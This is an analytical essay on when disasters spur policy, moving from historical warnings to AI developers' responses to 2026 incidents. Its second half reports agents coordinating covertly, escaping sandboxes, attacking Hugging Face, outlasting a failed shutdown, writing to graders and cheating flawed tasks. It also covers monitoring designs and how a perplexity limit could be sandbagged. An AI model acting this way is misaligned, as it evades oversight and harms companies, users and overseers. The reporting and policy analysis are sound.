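In 1984 the political scientist John Kingdon used the term "focusing event" for a crisis or disaster that calls attention to a problem. He thought policy changed when people could no longer ignore a problem, a workable proposal was available, and the politics were favourable. Thomas Birkland later made the definition precise enough to test. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) describes his "potential focusing event" as sudden and fairly rare. Such an event harms a particular place or group, or shows that such harm is possible, and policymakers hear of it at almost the same time as the public.

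Suddenness matters because groups that benefit from existing policy can often keep a slow problem off the agenda, but they have no time to do so when everyone hears of a disaster on the same day. In 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled about 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska. The US Congress had been deadlocked over oil spills for years, but it passed the Oil Pollution Act in 1990.

Birkland says "potential" because many disasters don't have this effect. American school shootings get enormous attention but seldom change the law, because each side fills the debate with its own account of the problem. Governments more often act after several events than after one. In *Lessons of Disaster*, Birkland names some conditions for turning awareness into policy, including media attention, organised advocates and existing policy ideas.

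Even a new law doesn't prove that a government has learned anything, since many laws only add money to existing programmes. Birkland argues in *Disasters, Lessons Learned, and Fantasy Documents* (2009) that official "lessons learned" reports often serve to show that someone in authority has acted, and contain little about the real causes.

Case studies can't show how often disasters lead to reform, because researchers choose cases that interest them. *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021) compared 85 countries instead. Each government had rated its own progress from 1 to 5 on 22 measures for reducing disaster risk. Countries that had unusually frequent or severe disasters between 2007 and 2011 did not improve more than the others over the next four years. The relationship between disasters and improvement was very weak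 and, if anything, slightly negative. Chile and Japan both suffered unusually deadly disasters, but Chile's rating rose by 0.85 points while Japan's hardly moved.

This is the best evidence against expecting disasters to bring reform. But a government may judge its own preparations more harshly just after a disaster has exposed their flaws, which would hide some real improvement.

Voters may be part of the explanation. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) found that Americans rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not on preparedness, although $1 of preparedness prevented about $15 of later damage. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* disputes this and argues that legislators underestimate support for prevention. Both could be right if people favour preparedness when asked about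 it but don't notice it when they vote.

### Late lessons and false alarms

The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) is the best-known collection of ignored warnings. It follows a 2001 volume on the histories of 14 hazards to health and the environment. For each hazard, according to the agency's *Twelve late lessons*, the contributors had to find the first credible scientific warning and establish what regulators did about it. Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, gave the first warning about asbestos in 1898, and Britain banned the last forms of it in 1999.

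The reasons for delay included poorly evaluated evidence, strong opposition from companies and established scientists, and institutions that favoured the short term. The European Environment Agency's *Science for precautionary decision-making* quotes the 2001 volume's view that a lack of political will seemed even more important than a lack of trusted information.

The first volume covered only missed warnings. Its editors also looked for cases of unnecessary precaution but found none strong enough to include, according to edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*. For the second volume, Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, examined 88 cases that other writers had called false alarms. They counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted on a suspected risk and later evidence showed, with at least 67% confidence,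 that the risk did not exist.

Of 88 cases described as false alarms, only four were genuine ones: the American swine flu programme of 1976, saccharin, food irradiation and a maize disease. About a third of the 88 turned out to be real risks, such as acid rain, and in another third the evidence was still unsettled. In many of the rest, regulators had never acted.

Hansen and Tickner's count doesn't establish their conclusion that false alarms are rare compared with missed warnings. They found that four of 88 alleged false alarms met a strict definition, but this doesn't measure how often warnings are false. For that, researchers would need a list of warnings compiled before the outcomes were known. The definition also excludes alarms that did harm without leading to regulation, such as the false claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism, which led many parents to refuse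 the vaccine. Some unsettled cases may also turn out to be false alarms. Hansen and Tickner's example of an unsettled case was brain cancer from mobile phones, and a 2024 review for the World Health Organization found no link.

### Five warnings compared

| Case | Early warning | Delay | Main response | Binding force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestos in Britain | A factory inspector's report, 1898 | 101 years to a full ban | Dust rules in 1931, full ban in 1999 | National law |
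| Ozone layer | A prediction by two chemists, 1974 | 13 years, or 2 from the discovery of the ozone hole | Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Binding limits, backed by trade restrictions |
| Chernobyl | Soviet engineers noticed a control-rod flaw, 1983 | 3 years, or 5 months from the disaster | Two treaties, 1986 | Binding duties to report accidents and cooperate on help, but no reactor standards |
| Covid-19 | The SARS outbreak, 2003 | 22 years, or 5 from the start of the pandemic | Pandemic Agreement, 2025 | Legally binding in design, not yet in force |
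| Colonial Pipeline | Ransomware had already stopped another US pipeline by early 2020 | 2 years, or 10 months from the attack | Incident-reporting law, 2022 | Main duties not in force by November 2026 |

In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland predicted that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. The chemical industry resisted regulation for a decade. In May 1985 British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica was thinning drastically every spring. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol 28 months later.

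Governments could move that fast because most of the work was already done. The United Nations Environment Programme had been running negotiations for years, and the chemical company DuPont expected to profit from substitutes. The first version of the treaty required countries only to halve their use of CFCs, but governments had designed it to be tightened. They have since phased out about 98% of ozone-depleting substances. The ozone hole may have mattered less than people remember. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later recalled that negotiators had set it aside because scientists still disagreed about its cause.

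After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, the Soviet government said nothing until workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout two days later. The International Atomic Energy Agency already had the necessary experts, and both sides in the Cold War belonged to it. By September its members had adopted two treaties on what countries must do after an accident, but these did nothing to make reactors safer. A treaty on reactor safety followed in 1994, but it relies mainly on countries reviewing one another's reports.

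The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 was a smaller accident than Chernobyl. It released little radiation and led to no treaty, but in response the American nuclear industry set up a body to inspect its own plants. Operators around the world copied the idea after Chernobyl.

Covid-19 killed far more people than any of the other events, probably over 15 million, and the international response is still incomplete. WHO members adopted a Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, but countries can't join it until members settle an annex on sharing dangerous pathogens and the vaccines developed from them. According to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026), members now aim to finish the annex by May 2027. Health Policy Watch's *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum* (2026) reports that one of the agreement's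 architects has warned about the effect of the delays.

DeLeo and colleagues argue that the pandemic was not a classic focusing event because it developed over months, experts had expected something like it, and it struck everywhere. It dominated politics, but by early 2021 they saw little sign that the United States had learned lessons it could apply to future outbreaks.

The Colonial Pipeline attack was much smaller. In May 2021, criminals locked the company's billing systems and demanded a ransom. The company shut down its pipeline, which carried nearly half the fuel used on the US East Coast, and drivers queued for petrol. The attackers never reached the pipeline's controls. A more sophisticated attack in 2015 cut off electricity to about 230,000 people in Ukraine, but only for a few hours, and it made little lasting impression outside the security profession.

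Within three weeks, the US government used existing powers to order pipeline companies to report attacks. A general rule has taken much longer. SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) explains that a 2022 law will require operators of essential services to report serious incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. The agency responsible missed its legal deadline for writing the detailed rule. In November 2026, five and a half years after the attack, the rule was still waiting for White House review, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*.

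Governments moved quickly where an organisation with the right powers or experts already existed and the remedy was cheap or narrow. The size of the harm doesn't explain which responses were fast. This pattern fits Birkland's conditions, but five famous cases can only illustrate those conditions, not prove them. For AI, the pattern suggests that a government which waits for a disaster before drafting rules will probably get only the narrow rules it can issue at once.

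### Eight conditions for an AI warning

The August 2026 LessWrong post that favours an immediate halt to frontier development sets out eight conditions that an event must meet to bring about effective limits on AI. Its examples include a cyberattack in which AI helps disrupt an essential service.

| Condition | What it requires | AI cyberattack on an essential service |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | The event is plausible | Yes. Similar attacks happened before capable agents existed |
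| Timely | It comes while prevention is still possible | Plausible, since criminals and spies already use agents |
| Visceral | It makes a strong impression | Yes, if people lose fuel, water or power |
| Sudden | People experience it as a single moment | Doubtful, because attacks may get worse gradually |
| Unexpected | It contradicts what people believed | Doubtful, because experts and films have predicted it for years |
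| Attribution | People see AI as a cause | Probably |
| Backlash | It turns people against further AI development | Unlikely |
| Response available | A worked-out policy has advocates ready | Left out, because it depends on preparation more than on the event |

Backlash is the most important of these for cyberattacks. The post predicts that people will respond to an AI attack by demanding more AI for defence. Anthropic made that case after the 2025 espionage campaign, arguing that the abilities that made Claude useful to the attackers also made it crucial to defenders. If a hostile state carried out the attack, the public would probably direct its anger at that state. The post allows that people might stop believing AI defence could keep up if the disruption lasted long enough.

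The prediction is convincing, but using AI for defence does not always mean ignoring the warning. If the danger is that criminals will find software flaws, finding and repairing the flaws first is a direct remedy. The post counts this as failure because it aims to stop the development of superintelligence, and better defences against criminals don't help with that. Using more AI would be a much stranger response to the Hugging Face attack, in which a developer's own agents ignored their limits. That attack was sudden, surprised many experts and clearly involved AI, but hardly anyone outside the two companies felt its effects.

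The conditions are a sensible checklist, though nobody has tested them as a set. If an event had an 80% chance of meeting each one independently, it would meet all eight only 17% of the time (0.8⁸ ≈ 0.17), so almost any event would look likely to fail the checklist. The historical cases suggest requiring all eight is too strict. Nobody could feel the ozone hole, and scientists had predicted damage to the ozone layer 11 years before the hole's discovery, yet governments agreed to limit the chemicals responsible. Covid-19 was extremely visceral, but it has led to much less prevention.

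### Whether persuasion has to come first

Holly Elmore founded PauseAI US, which campaigns for a pause in frontier AI development. She calls it a fantasy that a disaster will bring easy support for AI safety. In her view, an event changes people's minds only if it fits a picture of the danger they already have, and if they can recognise it quickly and know what to do next.

She imagines an AI system that kills several thousand intensive-care patients because it decides that this would reduce costs and suffering. The first reports come from one hospital at a time and attribute the deaths to a power cut or a faulty update. By the time investigators find the cause, much of the public has moved on, and some people are arguing about end-of-life care instead. People might even worry less about the next such event because they have heard of something like it before. That reaction is plausible, because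 in research on near misses, people who escaped harm often felt safer afterwards.

A survey of 2,618 Americans partly supports Elmore. In *Ready When the Big One Comes?*, Bechtel and Mannino (2021) asked people to divide $100 million between disaster preparation and relief. People who had lived through disasters or thought they were likely to face one did not give more to preparation. In experiments, though, support for preparation rose when the researchers told people that it worked well or cost little. This suggests that persuasion can help, but a different kind from the one Elmore stresses. Campaigners may gain more by showing that a particular policy would work than by explaining the danger again.

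Her argument is weaker where a few officials can act without much public support. The treaties after Chernobyl depended on governments and an expert agency and did not require many citizens to have a theory of nuclear safety.

Another essay on warning shots from August 2026 argues that governments don't need a disaster before they act. In the past, politicians could often safely wait for one because their own lives were not at risk, but a superintelligence could kill them along with everyone else. If they understood that, they would treat it as seriously as a possible war. The essay's main precedent is nuclear weapons, whose power governments recognised before anyone had detonated one.

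The history of nuclear weapons supports the claim that governments can take a technology seriously without a disaster, but it gives little reason to expect restraint. Physicists discovered nuclear fission in December 1938. Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt about a possible bomb the following August, and the United States responded by building one. In 1946 it proposed international control of atomic energy, but the Soviet Union rejected the terms and tested its own bomb in 1949. The first treaty to restrict nuclear tests came in 1963, after the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, fallout that poisoned a Japanese fishing crew, and the Cuban missile crisis. Governments that take a technology seriously can conclude that they must have it first. Greater alarm about AI could have the same result, unless leaders believed that a superintelligence would endanger its owner as much as the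 owner's rivals.

### Warnings that worked

Histories that start from disasters overrepresent ignored warnings, because a warning that leads to prevention leaves no disaster to study. Suppose that governments act in time on 60 out of 100 justified warnings. A researcher who starts from disasters and looks for earlier warnings will find only the 40 that governments ignored. The European Environment Agency's histories are therefore useful for learning why governments delay, but not for estimating how often they do.

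Some warnings have led to action without a disaster. In 1995 governments agreed to ban laser weapons designed to blind people, before any army had used them widely. The ban is little known, probably because the weapons never blinded large numbers of soldiers. Governments also gave up little by agreeing to it, since few armies depended on such weapons, whereas companies and governments already depend on AI.

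Hindsight also distorts the record in the other direction. After a disaster, investigators can usually find someone who predicted it, but officials at the time had to pick that prediction out from many that came to nothing. Contributors to the 2001 volume were told to judge decisions by the standards of their time, which helps, but they still knew how each case ended.

Sometimes nobody can tell whether acting on a warning prevented harm. Many older computer programs stored years as two digits, and engineers feared the programs would fail when 1999 became 2000. Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and very little went wrong. Many people decided the danger had been imaginary, while many of the engineers thought they had prevented it. Italy and South Korea prepared much less and also had few serious failures, so some of the spending was probably unnecessary.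 But those countries may have benefited from software that companies elsewhere had already repaired.

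## How AI developers have responded

A company can act on a warning without waiting for a new law. If its staff understand what they are seeing, they can stop a test or switch off a model the same day. OpenAI's staff had several chances to do this before the company's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026.

### The warnings OpenAI missed

The agents built their message board inside Artifactory, a service that supplied software packages to OpenAI's test machines. OpenAI dates the first message to 12 May, when an agent left a note asking others for a missing file. On 26 May an agent found a way to make Artifactory send requests to the internet on its behalf. Late that month, an internal team noticed the messages and some forbidden internet access.

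A month later, there was a clearer warning. Agents gained administrator rights over Artifactory on 26 June, and a security tool flagged suspicious activity the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that staff traced the alert to agents using the message board to move through the network. The staff on call decided the test could continue.

On 4 July the agents' traffic crashed Artifactory. The security team blocked one known way of gaining extra privileges, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the message board. OpenAI then restarted its security tests. By 8 July the agents had a new message board, and three days later they were running commands on Hugging Face's machines.

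OpenAI says the leaders of the July response did not know about the message board or understand what communication between agents could lead to. Different people had seen the messages, the intrusion and the crash, but apparently nobody with the power to stop the tests had connected them. The repair may also have made the tests seem safer than they were, as often happens after a near miss. OpenAI has since written clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern and who can stop or restart a run.

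OpenAI did act on simpler signs. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s maths-cracking AI kept escaping its sandbox, so it pulled the plug* reports that the company switched off the internal model that had settled the Erdős unit distance conjecture because the model kept getting out of its sandbox, a restricted environment. OpenAI restored access after improving the safeguards. In a post about models that work on long tasks, it also said it had begun monitoring an agent's whole sequence of actions instead of judging each step alone. Stephen Casper of Harvard told Scientific American that this kind of monitoring should be standard.

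### What OpenAI paused

When OpenAI discovered the attack, it stopped running its frontier models on research machines wherever they could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. It then let each kind of work resume after a separate check. It also quarantined the weights of the internal model that had led the attack.

The two-week pause that many outlets reported applied to only some of OpenAI's work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. Fortune (2026) reports that smaller training runs and work on customer products continued. The largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August, more than a month after the attack.

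Part of the slowdown followed from a rule OpenAI had set in advance. Its *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development for any model that reaches a "Critical" level of dangerous capability, even if OpenAI does not plan to release it. In cybersecurity, a Critical model could invent and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal. On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out this level for its next model, Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed Astra's development until the right safeguards were ready.

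This is a good example of a test with a consequence fixed beforehand. However, OpenAI ran the test itself, and its leaders can reject the advice of the internal group that oversees the framework, though a board committee supervises them. The company can also change the rules, and by 18 August it was planning to do so, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

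OpenAI's new monitoring uses a detector that examines the model's internal activity at every token and passes anything suspicious to slower automated investigators, which examine the agent's actions and reasoning. A serious alert goes to staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the work it covers. Heath (2026) calls this a substantial tax on computing, although the monitoring doesn't cover everything OpenAI runs.

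OpenAI also changed its training to reward agents for recognising that a task is broken, asking for clarification or stopping. The change addresses impossible tasks, which helped cause the July attack. The company is also training agents to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents.

OpenAI was slower to explain what had happened. On 24 July it promised a technical report but gave no date (Fortune, 2026). It published the report on 26 August. Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, had asked for "radical transparency" and $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defence, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. The report largely met the first request, since it included alerts that OpenAI's staff had mishandled.

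### The second escape

Less than five weeks after OpenAI announced its new controls, another agent reached the internet without permission. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time*, reports that the agent was working on a search task on 20 September. It could still reach a DNS resolver, the service that turns a website's name into a numerical address, and used it to send questions to a public chatbot.

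Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that monitors flagged the breach within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model ran for another two and a half hours. That was five times as long as the 30 minutes staff had to dismiss a serious alert. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) also reports that the shutdown failed. Asking a chatbot questions, as this model did, is far milder than attacking a company, but the same failure would matter much more with an agent that was doing damage.

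OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models a second time and stopped running the most capable ones. In Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026), the company said it expected to have to pause again as AI develops. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported on 23 October that training had restarted with internet access barred, so the second pause lasted about four weeks.

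By late September, OpenAI had acknowledged dozens of incidents from before 20 July in addition to the July attack. Some affected government websites in the United States and Australia, and in some, agents leaked ChatGPT users' private images. Outsiders found other possible cases. Transluce, a research group that evaluates AI, reported evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September. OpenAI had not responded to Kahn's questions about it when he published his article.

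None of this delayed Astra for long. OpenAI announced the model in early September, about four weeks after warning that it might be Critical. Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* appeared around the same time. OpenAI released an improved version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November, less than four weeks after training resumed.

The two pauses add up to about six weeks. Epoch AI's capability index has been rising by 14 points a year, so six weeks of progress amounts to about 1.6 points, or a fifth of the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. That is a small interruption to the trend, though a serious delay for a company racing its competitors. The true delay could be smaller, because much of the work continued, or larger, because the biggest training run was delayed longer.

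### Anthropic's restrictions and repairs

Anthropic took its most visible step before the summer, when it gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) describes several less publicised steps. In February, the company discarded three days of training after the model began writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that had never mentioned one. The model had apparently learned to write what a grader would reward, regardless of the task.

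By spring, Anthropic was creating training tasks faster than it could check them. It froze changes to the tasks for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of them, including some that a model could pass by cheating. It also found that it had accidentally trained some models on their written reasoning, which could teach a model to hide its thinking. Separately, it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and paused most new product features.

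After the July incidents, Anthropic stopped outside security tests of unreleased models and briefly stopped its own. It also suspended the riskier parts of reinforcement learning for several weeks. By 31 August the tests and most of the training had resumed, although Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) notes that some high-risk tasks had not resumed.

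Anthropic's new filter for security tests blocks an action that looks like an escape attempt before it runs, then ends the task and alerts a person. This is a better design than relying on somebody to answer an alert in time, as long as the filter recognises the attempt. Anthropic also now asks outside testers to confirm that each task can be solved, and to write boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet". A statement such as "You do not have internet access" becomes false if somebody leaves a connection open by mistake, and Claude had been told something like this when it treated real companies as part of a simulation.

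Anthropic tested its explanation for the behaviour by training a model on 80 real tasks that allowed cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other companies' systems and, to satisfy a grader, gave advice on making biological weapons. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models behaved less badly in the cybersecurity simulations. The experiment is good evidence that flawed training tasks can cause dangerous behaviour well beyond those tasks. It is weaker evidence for Anthropic's claim that its quality control is a major reason its models have done nothing worse. The company admits that its reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed tasks.

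Anthropic was less open while the pause was under way. On 19 August, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026) reported Anthropic's position that its guardrails prevented behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Twelve days later, Anthropic revealed that it had paused some training too.

### A threshold without a halt

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, ties the safeguards required for a model to its capabilities. Earlier versions committed the company to pause training if its safeguards fell behind. Anthropic dropped that unilateral commitment in early 2026. In remarks quoted by Firstpost, co-founder Jared Kaplan defended the change, saying "it wouldn’t actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models" while competitors were "blazing ahead".

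Kaplan's argument has some force because, if one careful company stops and its rivals carry on, the most capable models will come from less careful companies. But the argument applies equally to every other company, so if all of them accept it, none will stop. It also leaves out what a company can gain by pausing to repair a particular fault, as Anthropic itself did a few months later.

On 10 November, nine days before its shares began trading, Anthropic disclosed in an amended filing for its stock-market listing that it had met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this judgement on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. Acting on a forecast is sensible when progress may speed up quickly. Meeting the threshold did not oblige Anthropic to stop training, because it no longer had a unilateral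 promise to pause.

### Google DeepMind and Meta

Google and Meta have disclosed much less about how they responded to break-ins by their own models. In early September, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) described Anthropic as only the second leading developer, after OpenAI, to reveal a pause.

Google and Meta may have made similar repairs in private. If so, outsiders can't check the repairs, and other developers can't learn from them. OpenAI's disclosure in July led Anthropic to search its own records and find three attacks, so publishing an embarrassing incident can help the whole industry.

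### Pacing the frontier

Each company chose when its pause began, what it covered and when it ended. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the non-profit Guidelight AI Standards, told Nolan that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead. He also thought companies still lacked serious preventative controls, and the failed shutdown at OpenAI 18 days after Nolan's article appeared supports this.

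In July more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build a mechanism that could slow frontier AI development if necessary. The signatories included Pachocki, Kaplan, Jack Clark and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter within hours. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* credits two non-profits, Guidelight and Encode AI, with organising it. It also guesses that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had made a political calculation and did not oppose the idea outright.

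The letter's signatories made a modest request. They did not ask anyone to slow down immediately, and someone who thought a slowdown would probably never be needed could have signed it. According to Fudan University, Anthropic had already called for leading developers to coordinate to slow or pause training, with strict conditions.

Amodei had been more specific in June, arguing in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that governments should treat frontier models like aircraft. An outside body would test every model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block the release of a model that failed.

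Amodei's plan includes a power to block public releases. This would be a real constraint, but it would not have stopped the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI never meant to release the model that led it. The plan's security standards and prompt reporting of incidents are more relevant to that case. Amodei acknowledged that AI might soon resemble nuclear material more than aircraft and need stricter rules, but he did not want to write those rules yet.

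By October, Amodei had moved closer to that position. Newton (2026), in *Does intelligence need a hard cap?*, reports that he had called for "some kind of 'speed limit'" on recursive self-improvement. A speed limit would slow the rise in capability without capping it. If AI researchers could do three years' work in one, holding them to the old pace would give everyone else two more years to prepare.

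To enforce a limit on the pace of AI progress, someone would have to measure that pace. METR's main estimate was that Anthropic's pace had doubled, but other reasonable methods gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace. Under a limit of 1.5 times, Anthropic would be either well within the rules or far outside them, depending on the method. Newton mentions other possibilities, such as limiting how much computing power a system gets or how many copies of it can run. Inspectors could measure those more easily than progress, though more efficient software would weaken such limits over time.

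### Perplexity as a shared measure

At The Curve, an AI conference in Berkeley in early October, Newton heard several speakers suggest limiting intelligence itself, though they gave few details. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that on 22 November Pachocki proposed one way to measure such a limit. He wants developers to agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross them until they understand their models' behaviour better and have better tools for monitoring it.

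Perplexity is a way of expressing the loss L, the average prediction error that scaling laws describe:

perplexity = e^L

The 2022 scaling law gives Chinchilla a loss of 1.94, which is a perplexity of about 7. This means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between seven equally likely tokens. The lowest possible perplexity is 1, for a model that predicts every token with certainty. Stanciuc reports that OpenAI gives GPT-3.5 a score of about 0.99 and its latest models less than 0.8. Both are below 1, so OpenAI must be using a different scale, perhaps one based on the loss itself.

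The measure is useful because developers can calculate it during pre-training, before a model has learned to use tools or carry out cyberattacks, and because it changes more smoothly than most test scores. OpenAI's figures also fit a general pattern in which models gained new abilities as their scores fell, first fluent conversation, then expert-level cybersecurity, and recently solving open problems in mathematics.

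But if the limit covered only perplexity, a developer could stop at the agreed level and keep raising capability through more reinforcement learning, longer reasoning or larger teams of agents. Much of the progress since 2024 has come from reinforcement learning, which rewards models for solving problems rather than for predicting ordinary text. Small differences in perplexity also matter a great deal. In the earlier example, where a model learns to get one decisive token in a thousand right, the loss falls by 0.0045, which lowers perplexity by less than 0.5 per cent. It would be hard to enforce a limit precisely enough to catch that change.

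The limit would also reverse the usual incentive to cheat. Companies normally want their models to score well, but a company near the limit would want its model to score worse. It could easily arrange this, for example by submitting a version that spreads its predictions over too many tokens. To catch this, an outside tester would need access to the real model and text that the developer had never seen. Pachocki proposed that developers use common tests and check one another's safety claims, but he did not say where the first limit should be.

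### Limits relative to people

On 30 November OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, developed this into a proposal for superintelligence. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they want developers to limit how capable AI can be relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's abilities grow, and a developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards before crossing each threshold. Altman and Brockman wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future.

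Perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next token, is arguably the nearest thing to an IQ score for models, but it is a poor way to compare models with people. In 2022 Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found that people were worse at predicting the next token than even quite small language models. By that measure AI surpassed people years ago, when it still couldn't do most of their jobs. Defining a limit on AI capability relative to people would require a different measure, such as how long a task takes a skilled person. The definition would also have to allow for a model that is far above human level in mathematics but not in judgement.

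Their suggestion for the first threshold is more promising because it would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, which is closer to the danger than any score for intelligence. Pachocki has warned that models' written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what they are doing, so such a limit might apply soon. But monitoring isn't enough by itself. In September, OpenAI's monitors detected the escape within minutes, and the company still failed to stop it.

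| Proposal, 2026 | What it would measure | Who would enforce it | Could a rival ignore it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's testing law, June | Four dangers, in models above a computing threshold | Government, with outside testers | Not legally in a country that adopts it |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July | Not specified | A mechanism that the US government would help build | Yes, until the mechanism exists |
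| Amodei's speed limit, by October | The pace of AI-driven AI research | Not settled | Yes |
| Pachocki's common limits, November | Perplexity and other measurements | Developers, through promises and mutual checks | Yes |
| OpenAI's limits relative to people, November | Capability compared with people, and whether people can monitor it | Not stated | Yes |

Newton points out that no single company or country can impose a cap on everyone, and that the US government opposes one. OpenAI expects that many other models, including ones anyone can download, will soon match the abilities of those that attacked Hugging Face. An agreement among a few American companies would therefore hold back frontier AI only until someone outside the agreement caught up. The delay could still be useful, because a few extra months might be enough to fix the most dangerous software flaws or make shutdown systems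 work.

A more practical step is to let outside evaluators work inside the companies. Newton reports that Anthropic has done this and that OpenAI has said it will follow. An embedded evaluator with access to both the May observations and the June alert at OpenAI might have connected them. Embedded evaluators could also run a perplexity test on the real model. Their value depends on what they are allowed to see, whom they can tell and whether they can stop a run. METR's investigations faced such limits. OpenAI excluded some questions from the first, and Anthropic removed much of the evidence from the published version of the second.

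### Resignations and fears among staff

Some employees concluded that their companies were doing too little. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put his personal estimate of the risk of extinction within a decade above 10%, though he judged that current models posed little risk. Hubinger has stayed at Anthropic but shares much of Coxon's fear, though his estimate doesn't confirm that the companies are acting irresponsibly.

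David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had left the company by early October and called its culture "broken". According to Digital Market Reports, OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary. Both statements can be true, since OpenAI had slowed down twice by then, but first after a cyberattack and then after its new shutdown system had failed.

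On 8 October Yoshua Bengio urged safety-minded staff to leave the frontier companies. If many did, the companies would lose people who might recognise the next warning or organise again, as employees did to sign the July letter. But those who stay help build the systems they fear, and outsiders never hear their private objections but may find a former employee's public criticism credible.

On 24 November Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies reportedly had models far more powerful than their public ones, and staff had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some employees thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Axios relied on insiders, so outsiders cannot tell how common these views are or how dangerous the models would be with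 full safeguards.

OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back. The Hugging Face attack supports Anthropic's point about internal models. If both companies stopped releasing their best models but kept using them for research, the public would be better protected from criminals. But AI agents would still be working inside the companies, where a loss of control could start.

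### Whether warnings serve the companies

Critics suspect that companies use warnings to make their products seem powerful and to keep competitors out. Anthropic gave them a good example in June. It had limited Claude's help with some AI research because, it said, faster research could outpace society's ability to adapt, and it had not told the affected users. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* quotes one critic who complained that the company was starting to "pull the ladder up". Anthropic withdrew the policy, which could also have hindered outside groups that test models for safety.

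After Anthropic announced its pause, a Gizmodo writer argued that calls for coordinated action let companies present themselves as champions of safety without taking much initiative. The proposals for limits fit that description so far, because they include no numerical limit, inspector or penalty, and a company can support such a rule without giving anything up.

The pauses are harder to explain as publicity. OpenAI gave up training time and now uses a good deal of computing power for monitoring. Its disclosures also led to legal trouble, including a subpoena from Alabama's attorney general. A company that only wanted to advertise a powerful model would be unlikely to publish that its staff had seen an alert and let the test continue. But Hugging Face had already reported the break-in to the police, so OpenAI could not have counted on keeping its part in the attack secret.

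A company can have a commercial motive for a warning and still be right, but it may not act on even a sincere concern. Its commitment is clearer if it accepts a limit that costs it money and that somebody else can enforce. Amodei's proposed testing law would be such a limit if Congress passed it, and Anthropic has promised substantial money to support its legislative proposal. The law would apply only above a computing threshold, so it would cover Anthropic and its largest rivals but exempt most small developers.

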